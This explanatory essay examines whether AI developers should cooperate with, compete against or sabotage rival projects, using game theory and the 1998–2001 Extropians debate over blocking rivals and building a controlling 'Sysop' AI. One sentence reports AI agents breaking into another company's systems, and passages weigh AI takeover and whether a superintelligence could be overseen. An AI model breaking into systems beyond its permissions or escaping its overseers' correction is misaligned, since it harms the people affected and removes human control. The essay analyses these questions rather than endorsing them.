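# Should AI developers fight rival AI projects? Cooperation, sabotage and the cost of conflict

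## What counts as undermining a rival AI project?

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) compete for customers, money and researchers. Many of the people who run or study these companies also think that a serious mistake by any one of them could harm everyone. So people who build or fear AI have to decide whether to help other projects, outdo them, leave them alone, or try to change or stop them. The dispute over that choice began between 1998 and 2001 on the mailing lists of transhumanists (people who want to use technology to extend human abilities). Some writers there wanted to block every rival, and others answered that a fight among projects would lower everyone's chance of survival.

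A rival project is another group trying to build the same or a competing powerful technology. Undermining it means acting to make it fail or slow down, by lawful or unlawful means, rather than doing better work. Sabotage is narrower and means covert or forcible damage to a rival's systems, property or people.

*The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) ranks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the leading American developers at the end of 2026, with Meta and SpaceX (which makes the Grok models) behind them. China has its own developers. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) points to Alibaba, whose chief executive has announced more than 53 billion dollars of investment toward superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work.

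### Why a rival's failure may be bad news

In business, a rival's failure is usually neutral or welcome news. If a car maker sells cars with bad brakes, the drivers suffer, and pedestrians may too, but other car makers don't, and they may gain some customers.

Losing control of a very capable AI system would be different, because it would threaten both the developer and its rival. Roussel and colleagues therefore call it a public cost. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses the same idea in a model of two profit-seeking firms. It assumes that once either firm's AI gets ahead of what safety research can handle, a disaster becomes possible that would permanently end both firms' profits. Someone who thinks AI accidents will stay local, like brake failures, can treat AI rivalry as ordinary business and set aside most of the rest of the argument. But in 2023 the chief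 executives of three leading companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.

Drug companies, like AI developers, gain from being first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that they still don't skimp on safety because regulators, courts and customers make it expensive to sell unsafe drugs. The paper argues that these pressures are likely to be weaker in AI, because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a system is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a large enough disaster would cause more damage than the company could pay for. Each developer then has a reason to trade some caution for speed, and each is exposed to the risks the others take.

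If a careless rival can kill you, you have a reason to interfere with it that no car maker has. But a rival that expects interference has a reason to hurry, hide its work or retaliate, and its haste also endangers you.

### From help to force

Conduct towards a rival runs from assistance to violence, and most of it lies well short of either end.

AI developers help their rivals more often than talk of a race suggests. In September 2026 OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety problems, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* say the three companies also plan a joint body to set safety standards and hope to launch it by early 2027.

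Ordinary competition continued meanwhile. On 7 October 2026, Anthropic released a cheaper model and OpenAI began to roll out a new version of ChatGPT, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Such launches may hurt a rival badly, but a company would make them even if they did the rival no harm. Asking whether it would is a fair rough way to tell competition from undermining.

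Refusing help means withholding something of one's own. A company that discovers a better training method and keeps it secret is refusing to help its competitors, but it isn't interfering with their work.

Persuasion means trying to change what a rival wants to do. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the whole industry, including his own company, to slow the improvement of AI models. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI (Musk's company, which makes Grok) publicly endorsed the essay.

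Lawful opposition uses courts, legislatures and regulators. California sued OpenAI in late 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents of what he called "loss of control", including a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face, another AI company. A plaintiff can bring this kind of lawsuit to make a project safer or to stop it, and only trying to stop it counts as undermining. When a competitor lobbies for a rule or pays for a lawsuit, outsiders will have trouble telling which of the two it wants.

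The examples of sabotage and open force in the literature are mostly threats and scenarios. Fudenberg and Koh cite two proposals in which the United States and China would hold each other to a slower pace by threatening to sabotage or destroy data centres, the buildings full of computers where developers train AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes how a state that feared a rival's superintelligence might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against the rival's data centres and chip factories before the work was complete.

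Some conduct is hard to place on this scale. The United States restricts the export of powerful AI chips to countries outside its alliances. This is closer to lawful undermining than to refusing help, because the government is stopping willing sellers from supplying willing buyers. Theft is also hard to place, because copying the trained parameters of a rival's model helps the thief catch up without slowing the rival. Katzke and Futerman expect states to commit this kind of theft.

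### Not helping and not harming

"Do not cooperate with that project" and "do not undermine that project" are separate rules. A person can accept both, only one, or neither.

| | Does not undermine the rival | Undermines the rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cooperates** | Shares safety research and competes on products | Shares safety research while lobbying for a rule meant to cripple the rival |
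| **Does not cooperate** | Keeps its methods secret and builds its own system | Keeps its methods secret and damages the rival's system |

Most companies in most industries spend their time in the bottom left, neither helping their rivals nor attacking them. This option is easy to overlook in arguments about AI, because an argument against helping a reckless project can feel like an argument for attacking it. A developer may think a competitor so careless that sharing research with it would be wrong, and still have no good reason to break into its computers. Likewise, a developer can promise never to sabotage anyone without promising to help.

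Askell and colleagues use "cooperation" narrowly, to mean that each company keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety on the understanding that the others will too. The companies can still compete on everything else.

The top-right case looks odd but may be common, since three companies can undermine a fourth by cooperating with each other. Some critics called the agreement around Amodei's essay a cartel. Others, cited by Fudenberg and Koh, warn that government limits on AI could mainly protect the leading firms. The worry has a sound basis in economics. Companies in a price war would all be better off if they stopped, but their customers would be worse off, which is why competition law forbids price fixing. A pact to slow down is good for the public only if the danger it averts is real and serious enough to justify the lost competition.

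### Developers, outsiders and states

The same act can be wise for one kind of actor and foolish or criminal for another.

A developer with its own project can change the race directly by slowing its own work, sharing its methods or building something safer. But it also benefits when a rival falls behind, so other people have reason to discount its claim that a competitor is too dangerous to continue, even though the claim may be true.

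An outside researcher or campaigner has no product to protect and so may find it easier to win trust, but outsiders lack leverage. They can publish, organise, sue, and refuse to work for a project they think dangerous. In the autumn of 2026, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on the tools needed to slow frontier AI, because they could not do this themselves.

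A state can pass laws, ban exports, seize property and even use armed force with a claim to legitimacy that no company has. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a long argument against building superhuman general AI, argues that once companies are racing, only a national government can end the race peacefully. States also use milder methods. On 3 December 2026, White House officials met six companies that had signed an accord on AI safety, and the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. But a state may also be a competitor, and no one has the authority over the US and China that the US government has over OpenAI and Google.

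The distinction also matters when reading the evidence. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that want profit, while Roussel and colleagues and Katzke and Futerman write about states that want security and standing. Conclusions about firms can't be applied to states, or vice versa, without further argument.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Much of the disagreement about rivals is about which of two simple games the AI race resembles. In the first, two prisoners in separate cells must each decide whether to confess. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, both end up worse off than if they had kept silent. Here is the same game with two AI projects, A and B. The numbers are illustrative, with A's result first, and higher is better.

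| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A races, B reasons the same way, and each gets 1 when both could have had 3 by holding back. Trust does not help, because A does better to race even if it is certain that B will hold back. Both racing is the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which neither player can gain by changing its choice alone.

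In the stag hunt, two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. The payoffs below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), which covers both games.

| Stag hunt | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Now there are two equilibria. If both hunt stag, neither gains by switching, because the stag is worth 4 to each and a hare is worth 3. If both hunt hare, neither gains by hunting stag alone, so both can end up hunting hare even though they prefer the stag. A's best choice depends on how much A trusts B. If A thinks B will hunt stag with probability p, hunting stag is worth 4p on average and hunting hare is worth 3, so A should hunt stag only if p is above 75%.

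The games differ only in whether a project would rather race alone or have everyone hold back. The risk of a shared catastrophe can reverse that preference. In the first table, racing alone is worth 5 and mutual restraint is worth 3. If racing by either side brings a 50% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, racing alone is worth only 2.5 on average, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. The switch happens at a 40% chance of disaster, or at 20% if disaster counts as a loss of 5 instead of zero.

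People who favour racing usually see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a view that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes and then disputes. Katzke and Futerman say that this gets the game wrong. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would overpower any army on earth. They argue that a state that believes this should also believe that losing control of such a system would be fatal to itself, and so should prefer that nobody build one. This is a good reply to people who hold that assumption, but it has less force against someone who expects a controllable system to give a large but limited advantage.

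A stag hunt does not guarantee restraint either. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, the United States sees a 10% chance that its superintelligence would escape control and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it put the chance of a Chinese system below 10%.

More complex formal models depend on the same variables. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing is the only equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low and is ruled out when the risk is high. At intermediate risk, either outcome can last, as in a stag hunt. Roussel and colleagues add the size of the winner's prize, uncertainty over whether superintelligence is possible, and how far the leader is ahead. When the leader is far ahead, they find that it may pause for safety while the laggard races to catch up, a case that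 fits neither table. Even assuming a 15% chance of catastrophe from racing, they think there is little room for a mutual pause. These models help identify which variables matter, but we can't use them to determine which of these situations we are in.

There may also be no dilemma. In each round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both take the unsafe option do better than two who both play safe. Over a whole race, the safe pair expect 59 points, and the unsafe pair expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Playing safe therefore gives the higher expected score only if the risk of disaster is above about 13%. Below that, a campaigner who tells two well-informed racers that they would both be better off playing safe is wrong, though everyone else might be better off.

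The harm done by undermining a rival depends on whether the developers are in a one-off prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, a rival that understands its interests will race anyway, so losing its goodwill matters little. In a stag hunt, restraint depends on each side's confidence in the other, and Askell and colleagues point out that when one company visibly trusts another less, the other has reason to trust it less in return. An attempt to cripple a rival could then start the race it was supposed to prevent. Fudenberg and Koh find that mutual restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide what their newest systems can do, because a firm that breaks ranks can build a larger lead before the other notices.

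## Is it rational to block every rival until you can win yourself?

The bluntest argument for stopping every rival comes from the Extropians list, one of the transhumanist mailing lists where the dispute began. Between September 1998 and March 2000, a member who signed his posts "den Otter" argued there with Eliezer Yudkowsky about who should create the first superintelligence. Yudkowsky was designing an AI that would improve itself and wanted to build it soon. The argument took place in the threads *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), *Yudkowsky's AI (again)* and *IA vs. AI* (1999), and *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (2000).

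Yudkowsky and den Otter shared many assumptions, including that a Singularity was coming, meaning the creation of minds far more intelligent than ours and the upheaval that would follow. They called such a mind a Power. In March 2000 Yudkowsky told another member that he and den Otter agreed nobody could escape a hostile Power, even by fleeing to another galaxy. By his account that month, they also agreed that nobody could coerce a sufficiently advanced mind, even by writing its source code, so an AI might turn out kind or might wipe everyone out. They disagreed about what someone who wants to stay alive should do while others are working towards the first Power.

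### Den Otter's case for delay

Den Otter argued from self-interest. He wrote in March 1999 that staying alive is a good decision whatever the truth about morality, if only because it leaves time to think about morality later.

Den Otter expected a Power to endanger everyone else, even without malice. He reasoned that a mind with any goal has to survive to pursue it, and that more control over its surroundings improves its chances. Other intelligent beings reduce that control, so he expected a Power to classify them as threats or benefits and treat them accordingly. Its makers could instruct it to be kind, but a mind that can rewrite itself might drop those instructions through a glitch or for reasons no human could foresee.

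From this he concluded that any Power other than yourself is an unacceptable threat, whether it started out as a human or an AI. A rational person, he wrote, would therefore delay the Singularity almost regardless of the consequences until he could "transcend", or become a Power, himself. He had in mind uploading, which means transferring a human mind to a computer, where it could run faster and redesign itself. He feared Yudkowsky's seed AI, a program that improves its own code until it becomes a Power.

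Delay makes sense only if the world is likely to survive it. Yudkowsky thought the world probably wouldn't, because he expected weapons made with nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom, some able to copy themselves) to arrive first. Den Otter replied in August 1999 that there had been no nuclear war in over fifty years and that most people would probably survive one. He argued that people might also escape nanotechnology by moving into space, but that a hostile AI would kill everybody.

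Delay also has to be possible. Yudkowsky had forecast superhuman AI in 2020 and the first uploading in 2040, so den Otter calculated in July 1999 that someone would have to hold AI back for 20 years. He called this very hard but feasible, and added, with a winking face, that stopping Yudkowsky in particular wouldn't be all that hard. When another member asked in 2000 how he meant to "curb" AI, den Otter gave the much milder answer that private people and organisations could explain the dangers to the leading AI scientists and their funders. This is persuasion, although a campaign to make the funders withdraw would undermine rivals by lawful means.

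Another member, Michael Lorrey, pointed out an obvious gap in den Otter's plan. If everyone guards against even one Power getting there first, nobody will ever upload, since somebody has to be first. Den Otter answered that he trusted no one, so he wanted a small group to pool their money and upload at the same moment. What they did to one another afterwards would no longer be a human problem. He had proposed such a "Singularity Club" in 1998, writing that after the joint upload "all bets are off".

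### If only one can win

Yudkowsky replied to the March 1999 post within hours. He wrote that if only one human can ever become a Power, den Otter will try to sabotage every other effort, and all the others will try to sabotage his. He called the result "a snake-pit". A deathmatch is a fight of this kind, in which projects spend their effort disabling one another, so few or none benefit.

Den Otter's premise rules out the stag hunt, in which two hunters can share a stag. If two rivals each find any Power other than themselves intolerable, they have nothing to share. The only outcome both could accept is that neither becomes a Power.

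Den Otter could accept that outcome. He had said that he would rather have no Singularity than one that left him at the mercy of posthuman gods. If everyone blocked everyone and nothing else went wrong, the result would be a long pause, which he preferred to losing. To answer him fully, Yudkowsky had to show both that universal sabotage leads nowhere and that standing still was deadly. For the second point, he relied on his forecast of nanotechnological war.

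Yudkowsky had a better objection, which doesn't depend on that forecast. He argued that no one will help a project that openly intends to leave everyone else behind. In July 1999 he wrote a mock appeal for volunteers in which the organizers promise to conquer the world, reduce their helpers to serfdom and crush them like bugs. He thought that if den Otter somehow became rich enough to work alone, someone would get scared and drop a nuclear bomb on his laboratories. He concluded that altruism is the best strategy even for a selfish person. Den Otter replied that anyone who joined would get an equal chance to upload, but people outside the group would still have good reason to attack it.

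Blocking others can also damage the blocker's own technology. Yudkowsky compared it to steering a car by shooting out its tires. He was working on ways to raise human intelligence as well as on AI, so killing him to stop his AI work would also end research that den Otter needed. Dan Fabulich, who joined the debate in 2000, raised a similar problem with a ban. Yudkowsky's plan started with a better programming language and a good debugger (a tool for finding errors in programs), and Fabulich asked whether den Otter would outlaw debuggers too.

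### A peace treaty run by an AI

When the debate resumed in March 2000, Yudkowsky proposed an alternative called a "Sysop Mind", after the system operator who runs a computer network. The Sysop would be a Power that grew from a seed AI and carried out its initial instructions because it had nothing better to do. It would let everyone, including den Otter, upload and upgrade, but would stop them from harming one another. Uploaded people would probably reach the physical world only through the Sysop, much as a program reaches hardware through the operating system.

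Yudkowsky called this a peace treaty and argued that den Otter's own group would end up wanting one. Suppose a thousand people upload, each on separate hardware in space. If defence has an absolute advantage over attack, they are all safe, but Yudkowsky thought the history of weapons made this extremely unlikely. If attack has the advantage, they fight until one is left. Members who foresee this will want something to protect them from the others. They don't trust one another, so they can't give the job to a human and will build a Sysop instead. Den Otter partly conceded the point, writing that in a way his plan did lead back to a Sysop, "for the time being anyway".

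Den Otter didn't concede that a Sysop would be safe, and asked who would monitor it. He compared it to a government that put a chip in everyone's head to correct harmful behaviour, which members of the list would have hated. He would accept a temporary Sysop in an emergency, for instance if self-copying machines were consuming the planet. Yudkowsky replied that people reject such schemes because human governments are corruptible, and that an AI without evolved ambitions would not be. He had considered an override for the programmers, but decided that the public anxiety caused by planning one would be worse than the danger of not having one.

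This answer is weak because public anxiety is minor compared with a mistake that can never be corrected, and because it assumes that the programmers will get the AI's motives right, which den Otter doubted. The treaty also had only one author. Yudkowsky had written in August 1999 that it was not his job to care whether humanity survived, because he ranked whatever goals a superintelligence might discover to be right above human survival. A reader who believed him had good reason to see his project as another rival.

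### The odds of winning alone

Yudkowsky compared den Otter's bid for control with the Sysop. If there can be only one winner, and nothing distinguishes you from the other members of a group of a thousand, your chance of winning is at most 0.1%, and it is lower if the whole group might fail. Yudkowsky considered a 30% chance that a Sysop would work reason enough to choose it.

Asked where the figures came from, Yudkowsky said that the 0.1% followed from symmetry and that the 30% was "pulled out of thin air". Den Otter replied that the true figure could be anything, including less than 0.1%. Yudkowsky then widened his estimate to a range of 10% to 70%, which den Otter thought somewhat optimistic but reasonable enough.

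Yudkowsky defended the bottom of that range by arguing that anyone who puts the chance below 10% claims to be more than 90% sure that the project will fail, and that nobody knows enough to be that sure. This is a mistake, because being that sure doesn't require special knowledge. A plan with four independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, has about a 6% chance of succeeding. Yudkowsky reasoned this way himself when he dismissed den Otter's plan because it needed too many things to go right. The Sysop also needed several things to go right. Somebody had to build it first, its goals had to be specifiable, and they had to remain stable as it rewrote itself.

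The comparison is still useful because we can vary the 30% to see when the answer changes. Suppose that n contenders with equal chances fight and exactly one wins. Sole control is worth W to the winner, and a share under a Sysop is worth S. The Sysop works with probability p, and if it fails, everyone gets nothing. On average, fighting is then worth W/n and sharing is worth pS, so fighting is better only if W/S is greater than n × p.

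With a thousand contenders and a 30% chance of a Sysop, n × p is 300, so sole control must be worth more than 300 times as much as a share for fighting to be the better choice. With 20 contenders and a 10% chance, it must be worth more than twice as much. The last three columns of the table below show this threshold.

| Equal contenders | Chance of winning | Sysop works 10% | Sysop works 30% | Sysop works 70% |
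| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 300 | 700 |
| 20 | 5% | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

When the figure is below 1, a contender is more likely to win the fight than the Sysop is to work, so fighting is the better choice even if sole control is worth no more than a share.

Could sole control be worth 300 times a share? Yudkowsky said that nobody can have a thousand times as much fun with a thousand times as much mass. He asked den Otter to choose between a guaranteed six-billionth of the solar system's mass (an equal share for each person then alive) and a one-in-six-billion chance of getting all of it. Both options give the same mass on average, about 3 × 10²⁰ kilograms, or a third of the mass of the asteroid Ceres. Den Otter chose the guaranteed share, as most people presumably would.

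The argument depends heavily on this preference. In a later post, Yudkowsky compared a 10% to 70% chance of 10⁴⁷ particles, a person's share under the Sysop, with a 0.0000001% to 0.1% chance of 10⁵⁶ particles for the sole winner. He meant the comparison to favour the Sysop, but the upload plan gives more particles on average even at its lowest probability and the Sysop's highest. Den Otter's gamble would therefore be correct for someone who valued a billion times as much matter a billion times as highly.

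Den Otter didn't value matter in that way. He said his concern was survival rather than greed, and Yudkowsky agreed that greed made little difference. This strengthens Yudkowsky's argument. If only survival counts, a survivor under the Sysop does as well as a sole winner, so W equals S and the Sysop is the better choice whenever p is larger than 1/n. With a thousand contenders, the Sysop needs only a better than 0.1% chance of working.

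### A small elite

Den Otter's best reply was that n, the number of contenders, is small. He wrote that the real contest was with a fairly small financial and technological elite, not the rest of humanity, and that many of this elite didn't understand what their machines could do. If he was right, the bottom rows of the table apply, and the case against fighting is much weaker. With five contenders and a 10% chance for the Sysop, fighting doubles the chance of survival.

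But a smaller contest isn't automatically better for den Otter. The equal odds hold only for people who are able to compete, and someone without a laboratory does not have a 5% chance against twenty organisations that have them. When Yudkowsky remarked in 1998 that the Extropians had no money and no power, den Otter called it a major flaw. Yudkowsky added in his last long reply that a smaller group would be less likely to obtain the necessary nanotechnology.

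The symmetry argument is therefore less persuasive to people who have a better chance of winning. This matters today because there are only a handful of leading AI developers, far fewer than a thousand. If the head of one of these companies believed that only one could win and saw little hope of a shared solution, Yudkowsky's arithmetic would give them no reason to avoid sabotage.

That executive should still consider whether anyone would survive the fight, because the table assumes that someone does. A 50% chance that the fight destroys every contender would halve each contender's chance of winning and double every threshold in the table. With five contenders and a 30% chance of a Sysop, sole control would then have to be worth three times a share. The winner-take-all premise also needs its own support, and the economist Robin Hanson has disputed it.

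### Does some control beat none?

Den Otter also said that 0.1% control over a situation is better than 0%, but this treats a chance of winning as an amount of control. A contender with a 0.1% chance has complete control in one case out of a thousand and is dead in the other 999. Someone living under a Sysop may have no control over it, but on Yudkowsky's figures survives in 300 cases out of a thousand. Den Otter valued control as a means of survival, and Yudkowsky objected that he was pursuing it even where doing so made him less likely to survive.

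In his post of 24 March 2000, den Otter gave a better reason to want control: it rewards effort. An upload can outsmart other uploads or make deals with them, while a human facing a superhuman AI can only wait. He is right, and this is a reason to treat the 0.1% as a starting point. But the other 999 members can try harder too, so effort raises the average member's chance only if it helps the whole group survive.

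A deal could do this. Den Otter argued that the 0.1% applied only in the worst case, which he called the "highlander" scenario, after the film in which immortals kill one another until one remains. He expected the uploads to be clever enough to avoid such a fight, because each would know that an attack would bring a fatal counterattack, just as the nuclear powers knew this under mutually assured destruction. He gave uploads the same 10% to 70% chance as the Sysop.

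Yudkowsky had already explained why he didn't expect this kind of deterrence to work with nanotechnology. Nuclear arsenals are slow and expensive to build, and rivals can see them growing. During the Cold War only two countries had enough weapons to damage the whole planet, and they built them up gradually, so each could always retaliate. He wrote in 1999 that with nanotechnology, a single person in one laboratory might go from nothing to a full arsenal of self-copying weapons within hours. He thought self-improving minds would be just as unstable, because the first to pull ahead would improve faster and widen its lead.

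In the last of these posts, Yudkowsky nevertheless gave a 20% to 40% chance that a group of fully developed Powers could hold one another in check. He objected that the members would first have to get from a basement laboratory to a balance of power without anyone gaining a decisive lead.

His figures show how much depends on the rivals becoming Powers together. If a truce between finished Powers has a 40% chance of holding, the group needs a 75% chance of arriving together to match a Sysop that works 30% of the time, but only a 25% chance to match one that works 10% of the time. The chance of winning an all-out fight hardly affects either result. By this stage the dispute had moved from the number of rivals to whether they could keep pace with one another, and neither man had much evidence about that.

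### Trusting people, AIs and groups of AIs

Even a very good chance of building the Sysop would be worthless if the Sysop then turned on everyone. Den Otter thought people at least knew what humans were like. In 1998 he granted that Yudkowsky might trust AIs more than humans, but asked whether Yudkowsky trusted an AI more than himself.

Yudkowsky wrote that he wouldn't trust any mind unless he could see its source code, and that he would trust Elisson, the AI he was designing, over himself. Evolution had given humans a bias in their own favour, and he saw no reason for an AI to have one. He also thought that human minds would cope badly with being upgraded. Some people with damage to the right side of the brain sincerely deny that their arm is paralysed, and Yudkowsky asked how den Otter could be sure that nothing similar would happen to him while he was redesigning his own brain.

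This is a good argument against trusting an upgraded human, but a much weaker one for trusting an AI. Den Otter replied that the AI would start out as a flawed human creation, so he saw no reason to trust it more than its programmers. He was also right that an AI doesn't need evolved selfishness to be dangerous, because almost any goal gives it a reason to stay in existence and gather resources. Researchers now call this instrumental convergence, a standard worry about advanced AI. Yudkowsky had replied that an AI with the goal of protecting humans would not destroy them to protect them, which is true if the AI really has that goal and keeps it.

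His test for trust is also outdated. He expected to read his AI's source code, but developers today train neural networks, which are huge sets of numbers that nobody can read like a program.

The two also disagreed about how long the danger would last. Yudkowsky thought a Sysop that hadn't killed you within the first few hours never would, because by then it would have worked out everything relevant to its basic goals. Den Otter thought those few hours meant little, because the Sysop would keep changing for billions of years. If the risk were the same in every century, den Otter would be right that disaster must come eventually. But he would face the same risk if he uploaded himself, because his own mind would keep changing too.

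Den Otter suggested building perhaps three to ten Sysops that would act only on a majority vote, like the multiple computers in passenger jets and the Space Shuttle. Yudkowsky replied that backups belonged inside a single mind and that several individuals with the same architecture were "just asking for trouble".

Both had a point. Suppose that each of three Sysops has a 10% chance of going wrong. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two go wrong is 2.8%, compared with 10% for a single Sysop. If they share a design flaw that makes them all fail together, the chance is still 10%. The Shuttle's engineers guarded against shared faults by running the same software on four computers and a backup program, written by a different company, on a fifth. Several Sysops of independent design might therefore be safer than one. But they would also be Powers with different goals, and den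 Otter joked that they might begin by trying to assassinate each other.

### Build it as fast as possible?

In 1999, Yudkowsky also concluded from the snake-pit that anyone would have a better chance of getting what they wanted by creating an AI Power as fast as possible. He wrote that this was true almost regardless of how likely AIs were to be hostile.

The symmetry argument gives a reason to prefer a shared AI to a fight for sole control, but it doesn't address whether to build that AI this year or in ten years. To argue for building it soon, Yudkowsky also needed the premises that the world would probably destroy itself if AI came late and that more time would do little to make the AI safer.

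On the first, he expected nanotechnological war before 2015 and thought 2020 the most realistic date for a seed AI to become a Power, so every year of delay looked dangerous to him. No such war happened. Den Otter had told him he was overestimating nanotechnology, and was closer to the truth on this.

The second premise matters more. In July 1999 Yudkowsky described the probability of a friendly superintelligence as "absolute", by which he meant that nobody could raise it by trying. If so, delay has drawbacks and no benefits. But suppose that careful work can raise it, and that other dangers have a 5% chance of destroying the world each year. The world then has about a 60% chance of lasting a decade, so waiting ten years is worthwhile if it raises the AI's chance of turning out well from 30% to just over 50%. If the other dangers are smaller, a smaller improvement is enough.

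By March 2000 Yudkowsky's own plan conflicted with this premise. He was now relying on instructions that he would have to get right the first time, and he described the soundness of the AI's goals as something he could control. Good design would therefore raise the odds, but it would take time. He still wanted to deploy a Sysop as soon as it existed, and he pointed out that 150,000 people die every day. That is about 55 million a year, but raising the chance of survival of the six billion people then alive by one percentage point would save 60 million on average. The daily deaths can therefore justify haste only if another year of work would improve the odds by less than about one percentage point.

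Yudkowsky later gave up that conclusion. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival*, by January 2026 he was proposing a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres.

In 1999, though, Yudkowsky did not try to obstruct anyone else, despite his hurry. He told den Otter to go ahead with uploading and offered to help with research on raising human intelligence. He objected to den Otter's willingness to slow other people down so that his own technology could come first. Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology would blow up the world, but said he would do nothing to stop it. In 2000 he made this restraint a principle, which he called Nonsuppression.

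## Should supporters of one technology try to suppress another?

Yudkowsky first proposed the principle of nonsuppression on the Extropians list on 1 September 1999. Another member, Edwin Evans, had suggested that a few governments could postpone a nanotechnological disaster by making the research illegal. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Principle of Nonsuppression*, replied that supporters of the Singularity should perhaps agree not to start suppressing one another's technologies, though he wasn't yet sure. Four months later he was sure, and he included Nonsuppression in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), a statement of what these supporters had in common. He last revised the statement in April 2001.

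Yudkowsky tested the principle on nanotechnology, a hard case for him. Delaying it would have helped AI arrive before the short, planetwide war he expected, but he spoke out against banning or even regulating it. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he instead recommended "selective support", which means picking the technology you like and trying to speed it up. He pointed out that supporters can start this at once, without first winning the political power that a ban requires.

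He gave four reasons for leaving even a dangerous technology alone.

### A truce between camps

Yudkowsky reasoned that for every person who loves technology A and thinks B will destroy the world, there is probably someone who loves B and thinks the same of A. If each tries to hold the other back, they end up in an all-out fight, and less far-sighted organisations build both technologies. He saw this as a prisoner's dilemma.

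A truce works only if each camp prefers it to a mutual blockade. Den Otter told Yudkowsky that sabotage would probably get everyone killed, but so would letting him build his AI. Suppose you think the other camp's technology is certain to arrive under a truce and has a 90% chance of killing everybody. The truce then gives you at most a 10% chance of survival, so a blockade is better if it offers a higher chance. Yudkowsky could tolerate nanotechnology research because he hoped to finish first, but someone who expected to finish second would be accepting a loss by agreeing to a truce.

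The argument also depends on each camp having something to lose. An AI developer that tries to shut down a competitor can expect the same treatment in return. A campaigner who wants nobody to build superintelligence has no project for anyone to sabotage, so the argument gives her little reason to hold back.

### Leaving the technology to outlaws

Yudkowsky applied the gun lobby's slogan, that if you outlaw guns, only outlaws will have them, to nanotechnology. He expected a ban in the Western democracies to leave the technology to rogue states or terrorists, and he compared such a ban to refusing to develop nuclear weapons during the Second World War, which could have let Hitler win. In 2001 he argued similarly that because computing power gets cheaper every year, AI would come within reach of uncooperative nations, then smaller groups, and finally a lone hacker.

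The number of groups that could keep developing a banned technology depends on the resources it requires. Evans noted that nanotechnology takes a lot of money and organisation. So does today's AI, whose leading developers train their models in data centres that cost billions of dollars. For now, that rules out individuals working in their basements, but not a large state that refuses to join the ban.

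A ban may be worth having even if some developers evade it. Yudkowsky wrote that stopping development makes sense only if a few years' delay is worth letting an uncooperative state or group build AI first. That is a fair description of the tradeoff, and the answer depends on how much safer the law-abiding developers would be. If they have a 60% chance of building AI safely and the outlaws have 10%, pushing the work to the outlaws lowers the chance of safe AI by 50 percentage points. If the law-abiding developers have only a 12% chance, the drop is two points. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to get it right. Someone who thinks nobody knows how to build AI safely would expect driving those researchers out to do much less harm.

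### Laws that spread

Yudkowsky also thought that fear of one technology would spread to others. He predicted that anyone who campaigned for a nanotechnology safety act would end up with a law covering AI, brain implants and every other powerful new technology. He called this kind of panic the greatest single danger.

There is little historical evidence that restricting one technology leads to restrictions on others. By 2001 governments had restricted nuclear materials for half a century, and the European Union had stopped approving new genetically modified crops. Neither policy led to a law against more intelligent computers. Yudkowsky himself favoured limiting the spread of nuclear weapons and didn't seem to worry that this would lead to limits on AI.

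A rule meant for one technology can affect others that share an ingredient with it. A limit on powerful chips, meant for AI, could also affect weather forecasters and drug designers. This is a good reason to draft such a rule carefully, but it justifies having no rule only if the other technologies matter more than the danger the rule addresses.

### Who can judge what is dangerous?

The last reason was ethical. Yudkowsky wrote that human beings, with their evolved emotions, can't trust themselves to steer the future without safeguards. He argued that the end often fails to justify the means because it never arrives. He also couldn't presume to know better than the people developing "dangerous" technologies. For all he knew, AI would need hardware that only nanotechnology research could provide.

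One could accept the premise and still reject the conclusion. People who have staked their careers on one technology will tend to find the competing one dangerous, but they will also tend to find their own safe. If Yudkowsky couldn't trust his judgement that nanotechnology would start a war, he also couldn't trust his judgement that superhuman AI should come as soon as possible, and he was acting on that second judgement. Self-doubt is a reason to avoid irreversible steps. A hostile superintelligence could not be undone, while a government can repeal a mistaken ban, although people may die for lack of the technology in the meantime.

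### When force is allowed

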